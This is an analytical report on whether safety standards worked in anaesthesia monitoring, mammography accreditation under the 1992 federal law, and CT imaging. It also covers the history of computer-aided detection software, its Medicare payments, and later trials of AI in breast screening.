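Because serious accidents are so rare, the ASA began collecting closed malpractice claims from insurers in 1985 to study them. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989), anaesthetists reviewed 1,175 claims filed between 1974 and 1988. They judged whether additional monitors, including ones that did not exist at the time, could have prevented the injury. Of the 1,097 claims with enough information, they judged 31.5 per cent preventable, and thought that an oximeter and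 a capnograph together could have prevented 93 per cent of those. The preventable cases were mostly deaths, and cost 11 times as much to settle as the rest.

*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), a later study of the same collection, covered 522 claims over breathing problems, 85 per cent of which involved death or brain damage. Reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented 72 per cent of them.

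These studies identify the kind of accident that monitors might prevent, but the reviewers knew how each case had ended. In one experiment that Cooper describes, researchers changed only the outcome in 21 of the case files, from temporary injury to permanent or the reverse. The 112 reviewers were much more likely to call the care inappropriate when the injury was permanent. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether a monitor would have helped in a particular case. Claims files leave out the operations that went well, so *Closed claims studies in anesthesia*, a review of this literature, calls such data unsuitable for calculating risk.

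Australian hospitals reduced hindsight bias by collecting reports of near misses as well as injuries. In the first 1,500 reports, people noticed most of the problems themselves, and monitors detected between 33 and 45 per cent, depending on the batch of reports. When a monitor gave the first warning, it was the oximeter 70 per cent of the time.

### The disputed death rate

Supporters of the standard point to a steep fall in anaesthetic deaths. Fierce Healthcare's *SPOTLIGHT*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a fall from one death in 5,000 patients to about one in 200,000. AORN (2005), the operating-room nurses' association, gives a rate of one death per 200,000 to 300,000 anaesthetics.

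Such figures depend heavily on which deaths people count. The Danish trial counted any death to which anaesthesia had contributed, and found about one in 2,900 patients, nearly 70 times the rate of one in 200,000. The lowest figures seem to count only deaths that anaesthesia caused or that were avoidable. Even for avoidable deaths in rich countries, *Safety in Anaesthesia*, in Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, gives estimates from one in 200,000 to about one in 10,000. Australia, which probably has the best data, reported one death in 79,509 for 1997 to 1999 and one in 56,000 for the next three years, an increase the magazine does not attribute to more dangerous care. The fortyfold improvement in the popular version is therefore not a reliable measurement.

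Anaesthesia probably did become safer, but part of the improvement came too early to be due to the ASA's standard. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates of about 5,000 US deaths a year in the 1970s and about half that in the 1980s, but the later estimate dates from 1985, the year before the ASA's vote. *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (APSF Newsletter, 1987) reported that a large insurer's data already showed a decline in December 1986, when the standard was two months old.

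Critics proposed other causes. F. K. Orkin asked whether practice standards were "the Midas touch or the emperor's new clothes" in an editorial printed directly before Eichhorn's 1989 paper in the same journal. Islam and Auerbach list him among those who think safer drugs and better knowledge and training contributed as much as monitoring.

Eichhorn's *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity* (1990) describes a panel that October at which nine speakers debated what deserved the credit. The organisers had assigned each speaker a cause to defend, so most of the answers were predictable. William New of Nellcor, an oximeter maker, spoke for monitors, and a speaker from the Janssen Research Foundation spoke for new drugs. William Hamilton of the University of California, San Francisco, doubted that any real data showed an improvement. Frederick Cheney, who had been assigned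 to defend the standards, credited the publicity around them more than the standards themselves.

### The insurers' figures

Insurance records support the standard better than the death rates do. In 1987 the state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts began offering discounts to anaesthetists who followed the ASA standard and also used oximetry and, where appropriate, capnography. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that the insurer had previously averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. Between January 1988 and February 1990 it received two, when the old rate would have produced at least 13. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

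Other factors might explain part of the fall in claims. Pierce counted 27 major claims of this kind at the same insurer in the 18 months to the end of 1986. If both his figure and Turpin's average are right, the scheme followed an exceptionally bad period. Malpractice premiums were also falling for doctors in general in some places, so injured patients may have been suing less. The scheme covered the machines as well as the ASA's 1986 rules, so we can't separate their effects using these records.

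Harvard's insurer cut the risk rating of its anaesthetists, the multiple of the lowest premium that they paid, from 5.0 to 3.0, and their total premiums fell by 33 per cent in 1989 alone. Holzer (1989), an executive at the insurer's risk management arm, credited the profession's safety work in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, though "without benefit of scientific analysis". Eichhorn treats the cuts as a form of proof because actuaries do not lower rates out of generosity. Lower premiums suggest that insurers were paying out less, or expected to, but they do not show why.

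### Why members agreed

Discounts on liability insurance gave anaesthetists a direct reason to comply. Texas's medical liability trust offered those who followed the ASA standard 6 per cent off in 1987 and 25 per cent by 1990. The Massachusetts insurer rewarded the use of oximeters more than two years before the ASA required them.

Most members also had little to change. Eichhorn believes a majority already did what the standard required in their own way, and the ASA had left the expensive machines optional. Many doctors feared that lawyers would use written rules against them, although Pierce says this did not happen. Others were more afraid of outside control. Thomas Hornbein, who summarised the Harvard rules for the foundation's newsletter, warned that pressure to control medical costs could bring in an authority that doctors would like even less.

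Delegates were less willing to approve more demanding rules. In 1998 the standards committee proposed continual temperature monitoring for general anaesthetics longer than about 45 minutes, but the delegates deleted it (Eichhorn, 1999, *ASA Amends Monitoring Standards to Make End-Trial CO 2 More Specific*). When members could not agree on changes to the standards for anaesthesia in childbirth in 1990, the ASA kept the content and retitled the document "Guidelines". Eichhorn now thinks it highly unlikely that the society will write another detailed standard of care, partly because of the legal consequences. The ASA instead issues practice parameters, after exhaustive reviews of the kind of evidence that nobody had in 1986.

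## Did radiologists' standards make imaging safer?

Radiologists' standards made mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, clearer and more uniform. Clearer images probably helped doctors find some cancers earlier, but nobody has measured how many. Unlike boilers and anaesthesia, mammography also allows a comparison of voluntary and compulsory standards, because the American College of Radiology (ACR) ran a voluntary programme for seven years before a federal law made nearly the same standards compulsory.

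A blurred mammogram can hide a tumour until it is too late to treat, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Each exposure also adds a small dose of radiation.

### The voluntary programme

Mammography spread quickly in the 1980s. In 1985 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical equipment, surveyed mammography facilities with an association of state radiation officials. They found that image quality and radiation dose varied widely, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). The magazine of the American College of Radiology (ACR), *ACR Bulletin* (2023), reports that 36 per cent of facilities had unacceptable images. The American Cancer Society asked the ACR to act, and the college opened its accreditation programme in August 1987.

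Barnes and Hendrick (1994) describe the accreditation procedure. Each facility answered a detailed questionnaire about its equipment, staff and quality control. A medical physicist, a specialist in radiation equipment, then evaluated every X-ray unit on its images of patients, its images of a test object called a phantom, and the average dose to the glandular tissue of the breast. Accreditation lasted three years.

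The phantom is a plastic block that imitates an average compressed breast. Lillie-Blanton's 1998 testimony to Congress, *Mammography Quality Standards Act*, lists the 16 objects inside it: six fibres, five groups of specks that mimic calcium deposits, and five lumps that mimic tumours. The facility X-rays the block, and a reviewer counts the objects that show up. Under the federal rules that came later, a passing image must show at least four fibres, three groups of specks and three lumps, so the minimum passing score is 10.

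Imaging a plastic block cannot show whether the technologist has positioned a patient so that the whole breast is in the picture, so the ACR also grades clinical images in eight categories: positioning, compression, exposure, contrast, sharpness, noise, artefacts and labelling. Thompson (1999) reports in *Poor breast positioning thwarts mammo accreditation* that positioning was the most common fault in 1997. Images of fatty breasts failed more often on positioning, and images of dense breasts failed more often on exposure and compression.

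By 1992, 7,246 of an estimated 11,000 facilities had applied for accreditation, and 4,662, or about 42 per cent of the total, had full accreditation. The Institute of Medicine adds that many applicants knew a compulsory law was coming, so even this share overstates what persuasion alone achieved. Diagnostic Imaging's *mammography bill sets stiff quality standards*, a trade report of the time, says the college had surveyed and accredited 9,000 units, but that figure probably includes units that had not passed. *Mammography Services* (1995), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, estimated that between 37 and 44 per cent of the country's units were accredited in July 1993.

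Many applicants failed at first. Barnes and Hendrick report that 5,856 of 11,162 units, "68%", passed at the first attempt, and that another 18 per cent passed after reapplying. But 5,856 is only 52 per cent of 11,162. The 68 per cent would be right if about 8,600 units had completed their review by then. It is also close to the 70 per cent that ACR's *Passing Results* gives for 1994, so it is probably the more reliable figure, though the abstract doesn't give enough information to be sure.

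Inadequate clinical images were the main reason for failure, followed by inadequate phantom images. An audit of 20 new units also found an average of 5.8 problems in each, most of which made the images worse.

The voluntary programme had three weaknesses. Facilities that expected to fail did not have to apply. The ACR judged applicants on the materials they mailed in, without visiting them. A facility that failed could go on X-raying patients, who had no easy way to learn that it had failed. The ACR still treats its review reports as confidential, according to *The Accreditation Process*, although it now lists accredited facilities on its website.

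Michigan tried inspection and publicity instead. State inspectors tested 330 mammography units between December 1990 and June 1991 and failed 17 per cent of them. In a follow-up round that ended in January 1992, they failed 10 per cent of 453, as Diagnostic Imaging's *mammography inspection unsettles imaging vendors* reported. Because the state published the results, many women cancelled appointments at failing centres or demanded new scans. Some hospitals bought new machines and others applied to the ACR. The second round covered more machines, so a different mix of machines may explain some of the improvement, but the publicity clearly pushed hospitals to act.

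### The 1992 law

Before the federal law, the rules depended on where a woman lived. GAO asked a panel of experts for the most important mammography requirements, and they chose 18. Only Michigan and Texas had written all 18 into law, while nine states and the District of Columbia had none. Medicare had begun to pay for mammograms at facilities that met certain standards, but the facilities only had to claim that they met them. A Senate committee called the mixture of federal, state and private standards "confused and inadequate".

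Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in October 1992. From 1 October 1994, every facility except those run by the Department of Veterans Affairs needed accreditation and a federal certificate to perform mammography legally. The law also required a yearly inspection at the facility's expense.

The FDA received authority to write the mammography rules in June 1993 and issued interim rules that December. It could move that fast because it took most of them from the ACR, much as OSHA had taken its first benzene limit from the hygienists. FDA officials thought the ACR's standards were scientifically sound, and the law's history suggests that Congress wanted the ACR's programme to be the model. The interim rules governed American mammography for more than four years, until the FDA's final rules took effect in April 1999.

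The main addition was enforcement. Inspectors sort violations into three levels. Level 1 covers the most serious, such as staff without the required qualifications. Level 2 covers lesser failings, such as no recent equipment check by a physicist, and level 3 covers minor paperwork lapses. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA can suspend a facility's certificate or fine it up to $10,000 for each examination or each day of a violation.

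Inspectors soon found problems that review by post had not prevented. Of the first 1,843 facilities they visited, 119 were in serious breach. At 34 of these, at least one doctor who read mammograms did not meet the federal qualifications, and at 16, at least one had no state medical licence.

The FDA enforced the law gently at first. Almost 4,700 of about 10,000 facilities missed the October 1994 deadline, and the agency gave them six-month provisional certificates, extended by 90 days where necessary. Between October 1994 and August 1995 the ACR reviewed 7,525 units and failed 35 per cent on the first attempt. About two-thirds of those passed on the second. By July 1995, 93 per cent of facilities had full certificates.

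Congress had worried that facilities would close rather than upgrade, leaving women without screening. About 4 per cent did close in the year before the deadline. Between December 1994 and March 1997 another 1,085 stopped offering mammograms, but 922 opened or resumed. GAO's *Mammography Services* (1997) found that 92 per cent of the closed facilities were within five miles of one that stayed open, and concluded that access had not suffered.

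The ACR also gained from the law. It had lobbied for compulsory accreditation and wanted to do the accrediting itself. It became the main accrediting body, with more than 95 per cent of the work, and facilities pay it fees. Donald Lavanty, the college's lobbyist, said that the law "really set us as the benchmark". A rule that makes nearly every mammography centre in the country a customer of the society that designed it deserves some suspicion. But the college's standards were stricter than what most states had required, and its members' own facilities could fail accreditation.

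The FDA also checks the ACR's work. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Accreditation Bodies under the Mammography Quality Standards Act* for 2018 reports that FDA radiologists re-examined 50 sets of patient images and agreed with the ACR's verdict on 45. The ACR visited 48 of the 8,256 facilities it accredited that year, two short of the required minimum, and the FDA told it to make up the difference.

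### Did the images get better?

Every standard measure of image quality improved in the 1990s. The national averages for phantom scores and dose were published by Suleiman and colleagues in 1999 and reproduced in slides from AAPM, the medical physicists' society. The inspection and test results come from GAO for 1992 to 1997 and from the FDA for 2018.

| Measure | 1988 | 1992 | 1995 | 1997 | 2018 |
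|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average phantom score, out of 16 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 13.2 to 13.4 |
| Facilities that failed the phantom test | no figure | 11% | 2% | 2% | no figure |
| Inspected facilities with no violations | no inspections | no inspections | about 30% | about 55% | 82.6% |
| Average dose, in milligray (mGy) | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The share of facilities that passed accreditation at the first attempt also rose, from 66 per cent in 1995 to 82 per cent in 1997, and ACR reports 93.8 per cent for 2012. These figures are less reliable than they look. Thompson reports that 44 per cent of the 2,341 units whose clinical images the ACR reviewed in 1997 failed their initial evaluation, so this figure and GAO's 82 per cent cannot describe the same pool of applicants. And because accreditation lasts three years, many applicants in 1997 and later were renewing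 and already knew what reviewers wanted.

Inspection results have also slipped recently. The share of inspections with no violations was at least 80 per cent every year from 2010 to 2018, and FDA's *2023 scorecard statistics* gives 87.1 per cent for mid-2023. FDA's *MQSA National Statistics* gives 76.7 per cent for the first three months of fiscal 2025. Most of the new violations were at level 2, and serious ones remained rare, at 1.2 per cent.

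Image quality, as measured by average phantom scores, was already improving under the voluntary programme, and the law did not speed up that improvement. The average score rose by 0.9 points in the four years before 1992 and by 0.7 in the three years after, or about 0.23 points a year in both periods. From 1995 to 1997 the pace fell to 0.15 points a year. In *Improvement in mammography quality control* (1998), Hendrick and colleagues also found that quality control had begun to improve before the law. Physicists' quality checks in Colorado improved between 1990 and 1992, and technologists' checks among the ACR's applicants improved between 1988 and 1992.

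Making the standards mandatory seems to have mattered most for the worst facilities. The share that failed the phantom test dropped from 11 to 2 per cent within three years. A voluntary programme could not easily have reached these facilities, since more than half of the units had not completed it. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because a general rise in scores also lifts some weak facilities above the pass mark. Closures also removed some poor performers. State officials told GAO that many of the closed facilities either did too few mammograms to cover the cost of compliance or could not meet the standards.

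At the same time, states were passing their own laws, and the ACR's director of mammography accreditation said in 1992 that centres were already replacing equipment to meet the voluntary standard. Breast specialists still give the federal law much of the credit. Those interviewed for Diagnostic Imaging's *MQSA Historic success becomes regulatory threat* (2005) described mammography before the law as "horrific" and "desperately bad", though they were recalling conditions from at least ten years earlier.

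The average dose rose by about 20 per cent between 1988 and 1997, while image quality improved. Films also became darker, which generally takes more radiation. The average dose stayed well under the 3 mGy limit that both the ACR and the FDA used, and California had recently raised its own limit from 2 mGy to match. By 2018, after facilities had switched from film to digital machines, the average dose was back near its 1988 level and phantom scores were higher still. The slightly higher dose in the law's first years was a sensible trade if the better images helped find more cancers.

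### From a better image to a better diagnosis

The strongest evidence that image standards matter to patients concerns how the breast is positioned. Zagoudis (2016), in a trade magazine, quotes a 2002 study in which mammography detected 84.4 per cent of cancers when the positioning passed and 66.3 per cent when it failed. The study compared existing images, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. For example, some women may be harder to position and also have mammograms that are harder to read. But the gap is large, and it has a simple explanation, since poor positioning can leave a tumour outside the image.

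Phantom scores improved steadily, but they are an incomplete measure of image quality because they don't cover positioning. Of the clinical images that the ACR found deficient at the first attempt in 2015, 92 per cent were deficient in positioning.

A radiologist must still read the image correctly, and radiologists often disagree about the same mammogram. Two measures describe their accuracy:

Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

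Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologist catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women the radiologist correctly clears. Both depend on how long researchers wait before deciding that a woman was healthy. Suppose radiologists flag 80 cancers, another 10 come to light within seven months, and 10 more in the five months after that. Sensitivity is 89 per cent with a seven-month follow-up and 80 per cent with a twelve-month one. When GAO reviewed the field in 1997, researchers used both periods and disagreed over how to count ambiguous results such as "probably benign".

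The law set qualifications for doctors who read mammograms but no minimum accuracy. Each facility had to compare its positive results with biopsy results but did not have to meet a target. Some experts wanted proficiency tests or peer review, but the FDA and others thought these too difficult and expensive.

Doctors' skill is harder to measure because each doctor sees few cancers. A doctor must read at least 960 mammograms every two years. Gerald Kolb, a consultant to breast centres, told Diagnostic Imaging that screening finds 3.5 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a doctor who reads the minimum will see about two cancers a year. If the doctor misses one of them, sensitivity for that year is 50 per cent, a figure that is almost useless for judging skill. It would take a doctor reading the minimum between 11 and 18 years to see 30 cancers.

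GAO could not tell whether the law had made mammogram reading more accurate, because there were no agreed criteria for measuring accuracy and no comparable data from before the law. Cancer registries recorded the stage of each tumour but not whether a mammogram had found it. The best-established federal registries had data only up to 1994, the year before inspections began. The law funded a research consortium to collect better data, but this helps to track accuracy only from then on.

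Later evidence suggests that the quality of mammogram reading stayed uneven. In 2005 the Institute of Medicine found that the technical side of mammography had become less variable since 1994, but interpretation was still quite variable. In 2010 Diana Miglioretti and colleagues published criteria for acceptable performance, covering sensitivity, specificity and three other measures. AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* reports that they later revised the criteria because readers objected to judging each measure separately. According to Radiology Today, a national study of 1,223 radiologists found that between 52 and 77 per cent were in the acceptable range, depending on the measure. Without comparable earlier figures, nobody can say whether the law raised those shares.

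Radiologists have been less willing to accept standards for their own judgement than for their machines. The Institute of Medicine's committee proposed that every centre collect data on cancer detection, how often doctors call women back, and how often a positive reading turns out to be cancer. The ACR and the Society of Breast Imaging wanted higher payment before anyone adopted the recommendations. Daniel Kopans of Massachusetts General Hospital complained that the committee's report treated radiologists as people who "need to be whipped into line".

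Their objections went beyond self-interest. According to ACR data, complying with the existing law cost at least $14 per mammogram, and mammography already paid badly. In a Massachusetts survey of 63 radiology trainees, only one wanted a fellowship in breast imaging, though the most common reason for not wanting one was fear of lawsuits. A rule that drives away doctors who read mammograms could delay diagnoses even while improving the average quality of those who remain.

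### Did fewer women die?

Screening clearly saves lives. The Institute of Medicine cites randomised trials in which it reduced deaths from breast cancer by about 20 to 30 per cent. The ACR's magazine credits mammography screening with the entire 40 per cent fall in breast cancer deaths since the mid-1980s, but other researchers attribute part of the fall to better treatment.

It is harder to establish whether the standards saved additional lives. American deaths from breast cancer began to fall around 1990, four years before the law's deadline. The share of women aged 50 and over who had had a mammogram in the past year also rose, from 26 per cent in 1987 to 57 per cent in 1995. That increase would have reduced deaths even if image quality had not changed.

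State rules varied before 1994, which could allow a better test. If the law helped to catch cancers early, diagnoses of advanced cancer should have fallen most in the states that had no rules of their own. Officials in four such states told GAO that they expected quality to improve greatly, while Michigan's officials expected a smaller improvement. But these were forecasts about quality, and GAO had no suitable patient data to test them.

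### CT scans

Barnes and Hendrick wondered in 1994 whether other kinds of imaging had the same problems as mammography. Computed tomography (CT), which combines many X-ray measurements into cross-sections of the body, usually delivers a much larger dose of radiation than a mammogram. The ACR extended accreditation to CT in 2002, again as a voluntary programme.

A 2008 law required CT suppliers to be accredited by 1 January 2012 to receive Medicare payments. At least one large private insurer adopted the same condition. Physicists at the Mayo Clinic, writing in *Abstracts of the 2013 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2013), credit these payment rules with the widespread adoption of accreditation. By 2024 the American College of Radiology had accredited 7,013 CT facilities, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Top Accomplishments*.

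Medicare's payment rule makes it harder to credit the profession's own efforts with any fall in CT dose after 2008, because many suppliers were preparing for accreditation in the same years. Hospitals might offer a comparison, since the rule covered suppliers outside them. If doses fell equally in hospitals and at those suppliers, the rule is unlikely to be the main cause, though new scanners or advice from radiologists' societies could be. Dose is also a process measure, and any cancers that CT radiation causes would appear years or decades later, as the leukaemias did among the Ohio benzene workers.

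## How did radiologists' societies handle software before modern AI?

Radiologists' societies gave cautious advice about software, but it had little effect on how widely doctors used it. In 2008 the American College of Radiology (ACR) told members that computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, was not a standard of care. By then CAD was used on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms, largely because Medicare paid extra for it. The ACR later backed a law that would have made other doctors consult criteria like its own before ordering scans. Medicare's administrators abandoned the effort after trying for almost a decade to implement the law.

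### How CAD worked

The early systems scanned the X-ray film into a digital image and searched it for patterns typical of cancer, mainly specks of calcium and dense lumps. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram unaided first, then decide whether any of the software's marks needed a second look. Some radiologists checked the marks first, and one consultant blamed this practice for unnecessary biopsies.

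Cancer is rare among women who come for screening, so nearly all of CAD's marks were false alarms. By the most optimistic estimates, CAD would raise the number of cancers found by a fifth, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. According to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, where some of CAD's evaluators worked, the software put about three false marks on each screening test. A radiologist therefore had to dismiss about 3,000 false marks to find that one extra cancer.

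The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. The early studies that favoured CAD were laboratory tests of how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Software that scores well on such a test may still not help radiologists find more cancers in a busy clinic, because they may dismiss a marked tumour along with the software's other marks.

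### The payment that the ACR opposed

Mammography paid badly in 2000, and the ACR had already decided to lobby Congress directly for a higher fee. Diagnostic Imaging's *ACR leaves mammography fee decisions up to Congress* (2000) reported that Medicare paid $66.81 for a standard screening examination, only 7 per cent more than in 1996.

That autumn, members of Congress introduced bills to pay 150 per cent of the film rate for mammograms made with new technology. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*, the head of Fischer Imaging, which was developing a digital mammography machine, said that his company and GE Medical Systems backed the bills, but GE would not confirm this. The Susan G. Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, a patients' charity, also supported the bills.

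The ACR opposed the plan. Harvey Neiman, chairman of its board, wrote to Congress that the provision could suggest that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decided what was medically appropriate. The college also objected that nobody had independently shown the new technology to be better than existing methods.

Congress passed the provision in December 2000 anyway. Besides the higher rate for digital machines, the law added $15 when a clinic digitized a film and ran detection software on it. Only R2's product qualified at the time, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. The standard fee was about to become $69.23, so a clinic could earn roughly 22 per cent more by using the software.

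The evidence supported the ACR's position, but the position also served its members' interests. Charles Showalter, one of the college's lobbyists, worried that the money for new technology might come out of the pool that paid for film mammography, which most clinics used. The college wanted a higher fee for all its members who read mammograms, but the law rewarded only those who bought particular machines. The college's objections concerned digital mammography more than CAD, which was a small part of the law.

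### From 5 to 74 per cent

The extra payments began on 1 April 2001, according to *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), which HCFA, the agency that then ran Medicare, sent to Medicare's contractors. From 2002 Medicare paid for screening mammography under its ordinary fee schedule, according to *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary for the medical device industry, and CAD got its own, higher rate.

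AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives Medicare's rate for CAD on a mammogram as $17.14 in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003. The 2002 figure is probably a misprint for $17.74, which matches the sum of the two parts the article lists and the 7.8 per cent rise it reports. Of the $19.13, only $3.31 paid for the doctor's work. The other $15.82 went to whoever owned the equipment, in some cases the radiologists. At the 2003 rate, a practice that ran CAD on 5,000 Medicare mammograms a year would have received about $96,000, which would have helped to pay for the machine.

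Among Medicare patients aged 68 to 89, use of computer-aided detection with screening mammograms rose from 4.8 per cent in 2001 to 26.9 per cent in 2003. These figures come from a 2010 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, as summarised by Health Imaging's *AIM*. By 2008 the share was 74 per cent, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

Payment is the most likely cause of the rise, since FDA approval alone had produced very little use in three years. But only one approved product was on the market in 2000, so use would probably have grown somewhat as other firms entered. Fenton's team wrote that manufacturers had regarded Medicare coverage as critical and lobbied for it. The team also pointed out that Congress had closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to ask about the evidence.

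### The ACR's advice

In April 2007 Fenton and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that screening was less accurate at facilities that used computer-aided detection (CAD), and that their biopsy rate was 19.7 per cent higher. The study covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities, but only seven of the facilities used CAD and only 7 per cent of the mammograms were read with it. The radiologists who used CAD were also different people from those who did not.

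The ACR (2007) responded in May that the study raised "serious questions about the utility of CAD" but that it was "unwarranted to consider abandoning" the technology. It argued that accuracy had fallen because of extra false alarms, and that CAD had not caused radiologists to miss cancers. It added that other studies had found a few more cancers with CAD, and that newer versions of the software might perform better.

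Some of the defence of computer-aided detection (CAD) was fair. A meta-analysis that Karla Kerlikowske of the University of California, San Francisco, cited in 2010 implied that using CAD on 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers, but would cause 1,190 false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. A large British randomised trial had also found, in 2008, that one reader with CAD detected about as many cancers as two readers without it. Pointing to newer software is a weaker defence, because the same argument can be used against any study of patients. Researchers need years to learn which women had cancer, and by then the manufacturer has released another version.

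The college's formal advice was more cautious than its press statement. In its mammography guideline, the ACR (2008) wrote that CAD "may be used" and may slightly increase sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch. But it noted that this came with more false alarms and more women called back, and that CAD was "not considered" a standard of care. In the same paragraph, it gave the same advice on having a second radiologist read each mammogram.

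This was a reasonable summary of the evidence at the time, but it left every decision to the individual practice. The paragraph did not ask practices to check how the software performed on their own patients, which the ACR's 2026 practice parameter on AI does cover. Accreditation did not make up for this omission, because it did not test how accurately doctors read the images.

There is little record of what the college itself did about CAD after 2008. In 2011, when Fenton's team published a second negative study, individual radiologists argued about it in the trade press. Michael Linver, who practised in New Mexico, objected that the data ran only from 1998 to 2006 and that CAD had improved greatly since. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh told Yee, in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, that she took the study as a warning. She suspected that radiologists had grown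 complacent about subtle lumps, which CAD marked less reliably than calcium specks.

### The same radiologists, with and without CAD

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) dealt with several of these objections. The study used the research consortium that the 1992 mammography law had funded, and included only digital mammograms, so old film could not explain the results. It covered 625,625 screening examinations of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Radiologists read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without. According to cancer registries, 3,159 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

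| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared), all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Very early cancers still confined to the milk ducts, per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity, the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the same 107 | 90.7% | 89.6% |

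Across all the radiologists, only the difference in very early cancers was statistically significant. It is uncertain whether finding more of them helps women, because some would never have caused harm. In 2007 the ACR had argued against discounting the value of finding them. The results did not change when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, in case people needed time to learn it.

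Comparing all the readings with CAD to all the readings without it could make CAD look worse than it is, if better radiologists tend to work at clinics that don't use it. Lehman's team therefore looked separately at the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both ways, typically because they worked at some sites that had CAD and others that did not. To remove the effect of differences in skill between radiologists, the statistical model compared each radiologist's readings only with that same radiologist's other readings. It also adjusted for the woman's age, her race and the time since her last mammogram.

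The same radiologists missed more cancers when they used CAD. They caught 83.3% of cancers with the software, compared with 89.6% without it. After adjustments, the odds of catching a cancer (the share caught divided by the share missed) were about half as high with CAD as without it (odds ratio 0.53).

The finding is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. These radiologists used CAD for most of their work and read only 45,990 examinations without it. At the study's overall cancer rate, that group would contain about 230 cancers, and a gap of 6.3 percentage points is about 15 of them. The confidence interval, 0.29 to 0.97, only just excludes no effect. Clinics with CAD may also have seen women whose mammograms were harder to read. The researchers advised caution about this part of the study.

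Lehman suggested a plausible mechanism, though, in which radiologists relied too heavily on CAD and passed over suspicious areas it had not marked. An earlier laboratory study supports this, finding that radiologists were less likely to call a visible lump abnormal when the software had left it unmarked.

The main result, that CAD did not help, is much better supported than the suggestion that it did harm. With nearly half a million CAD readings, an improvement of one more cancer detected per 1,000 women should have been easy to see, and there was no sign of it.

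### What became of the payment

Lehman's team put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year. Medicare paid about $7 per examination for it, and many private insurers paid over $20. Miglioretti, the study's senior author, called the total a likely underestimate because it was based on Medicare's $7. But Americans had about 38.8 million mammograms a year, about 80 per cent of them for screening, and 83 per cent of those were digital and read with CAD. That makes roughly 26 million examinations, which would cost only about $180 million at $7 each, so the $400 million must already include many payments at the private rate.

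*Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* (Yee, 2015) reported that Fenton had written an editorial saying Congress should withdraw the Medicare benefit for CAD. Lehman told Yee that CAD was "a story of getting ahead of ourselves" and praised the ACR for asking radiologists to take responsibility for their profession.

Payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) software changed through billing codes. The American Medical Association, the general society for US doctors, maintains the codes that doctors use to bill insurers. For 2017, its coding panel deleted the separate codes for CAD and created new ones for mammography "including CAD when performed", according to AuntMinnie's *How to prepare for radiology coding changes in 2017*. Medicare kept its own temporary codes for at least another year, but it stopped paying separately for CAD and raised the fee for the mammogram, according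 to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* A clinic now earns the same fee whether or not it uses the software. The private insurer Aetna also covers mammograms under the combined codes.

*Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), in the association's coding newsletter *CPT Assistant*, explained that CAD was now typically performed with mammography, so the combined codes reflected "the current standard of care". In 2008 the ACR had written that CAD was not the standard of care. The newsletter's phrase probably meant only that CAD was common, and it had become common because Medicare paid for it. But a patient's lawyer could quote the phrase against a radiologist who had read a mammogram without CAD.

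### Trials of modern AI

Newer mammography software has done much better than older CAD, which searched for features that engineers had largely specified in advance. Current systems are instead trained to recognize cancer on very large collections of past mammograms. Clinics also use the newer software differently. In the Swedish MASAI trial, it scored each woman's mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Europe.

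The trial randomised about 106,000 women. In results published in 2025, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, while doing 44 per cent fewer readings. In follow-up results published in 2026, sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds, which screening had missed or which had grown quickly, were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could have been due to chance, but the result was good evidence that doing less reading had not caused radiologists to miss more cancers.

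A German study of 463,094 women, also published in 2025, had a similar result. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, without calling more women back. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's.

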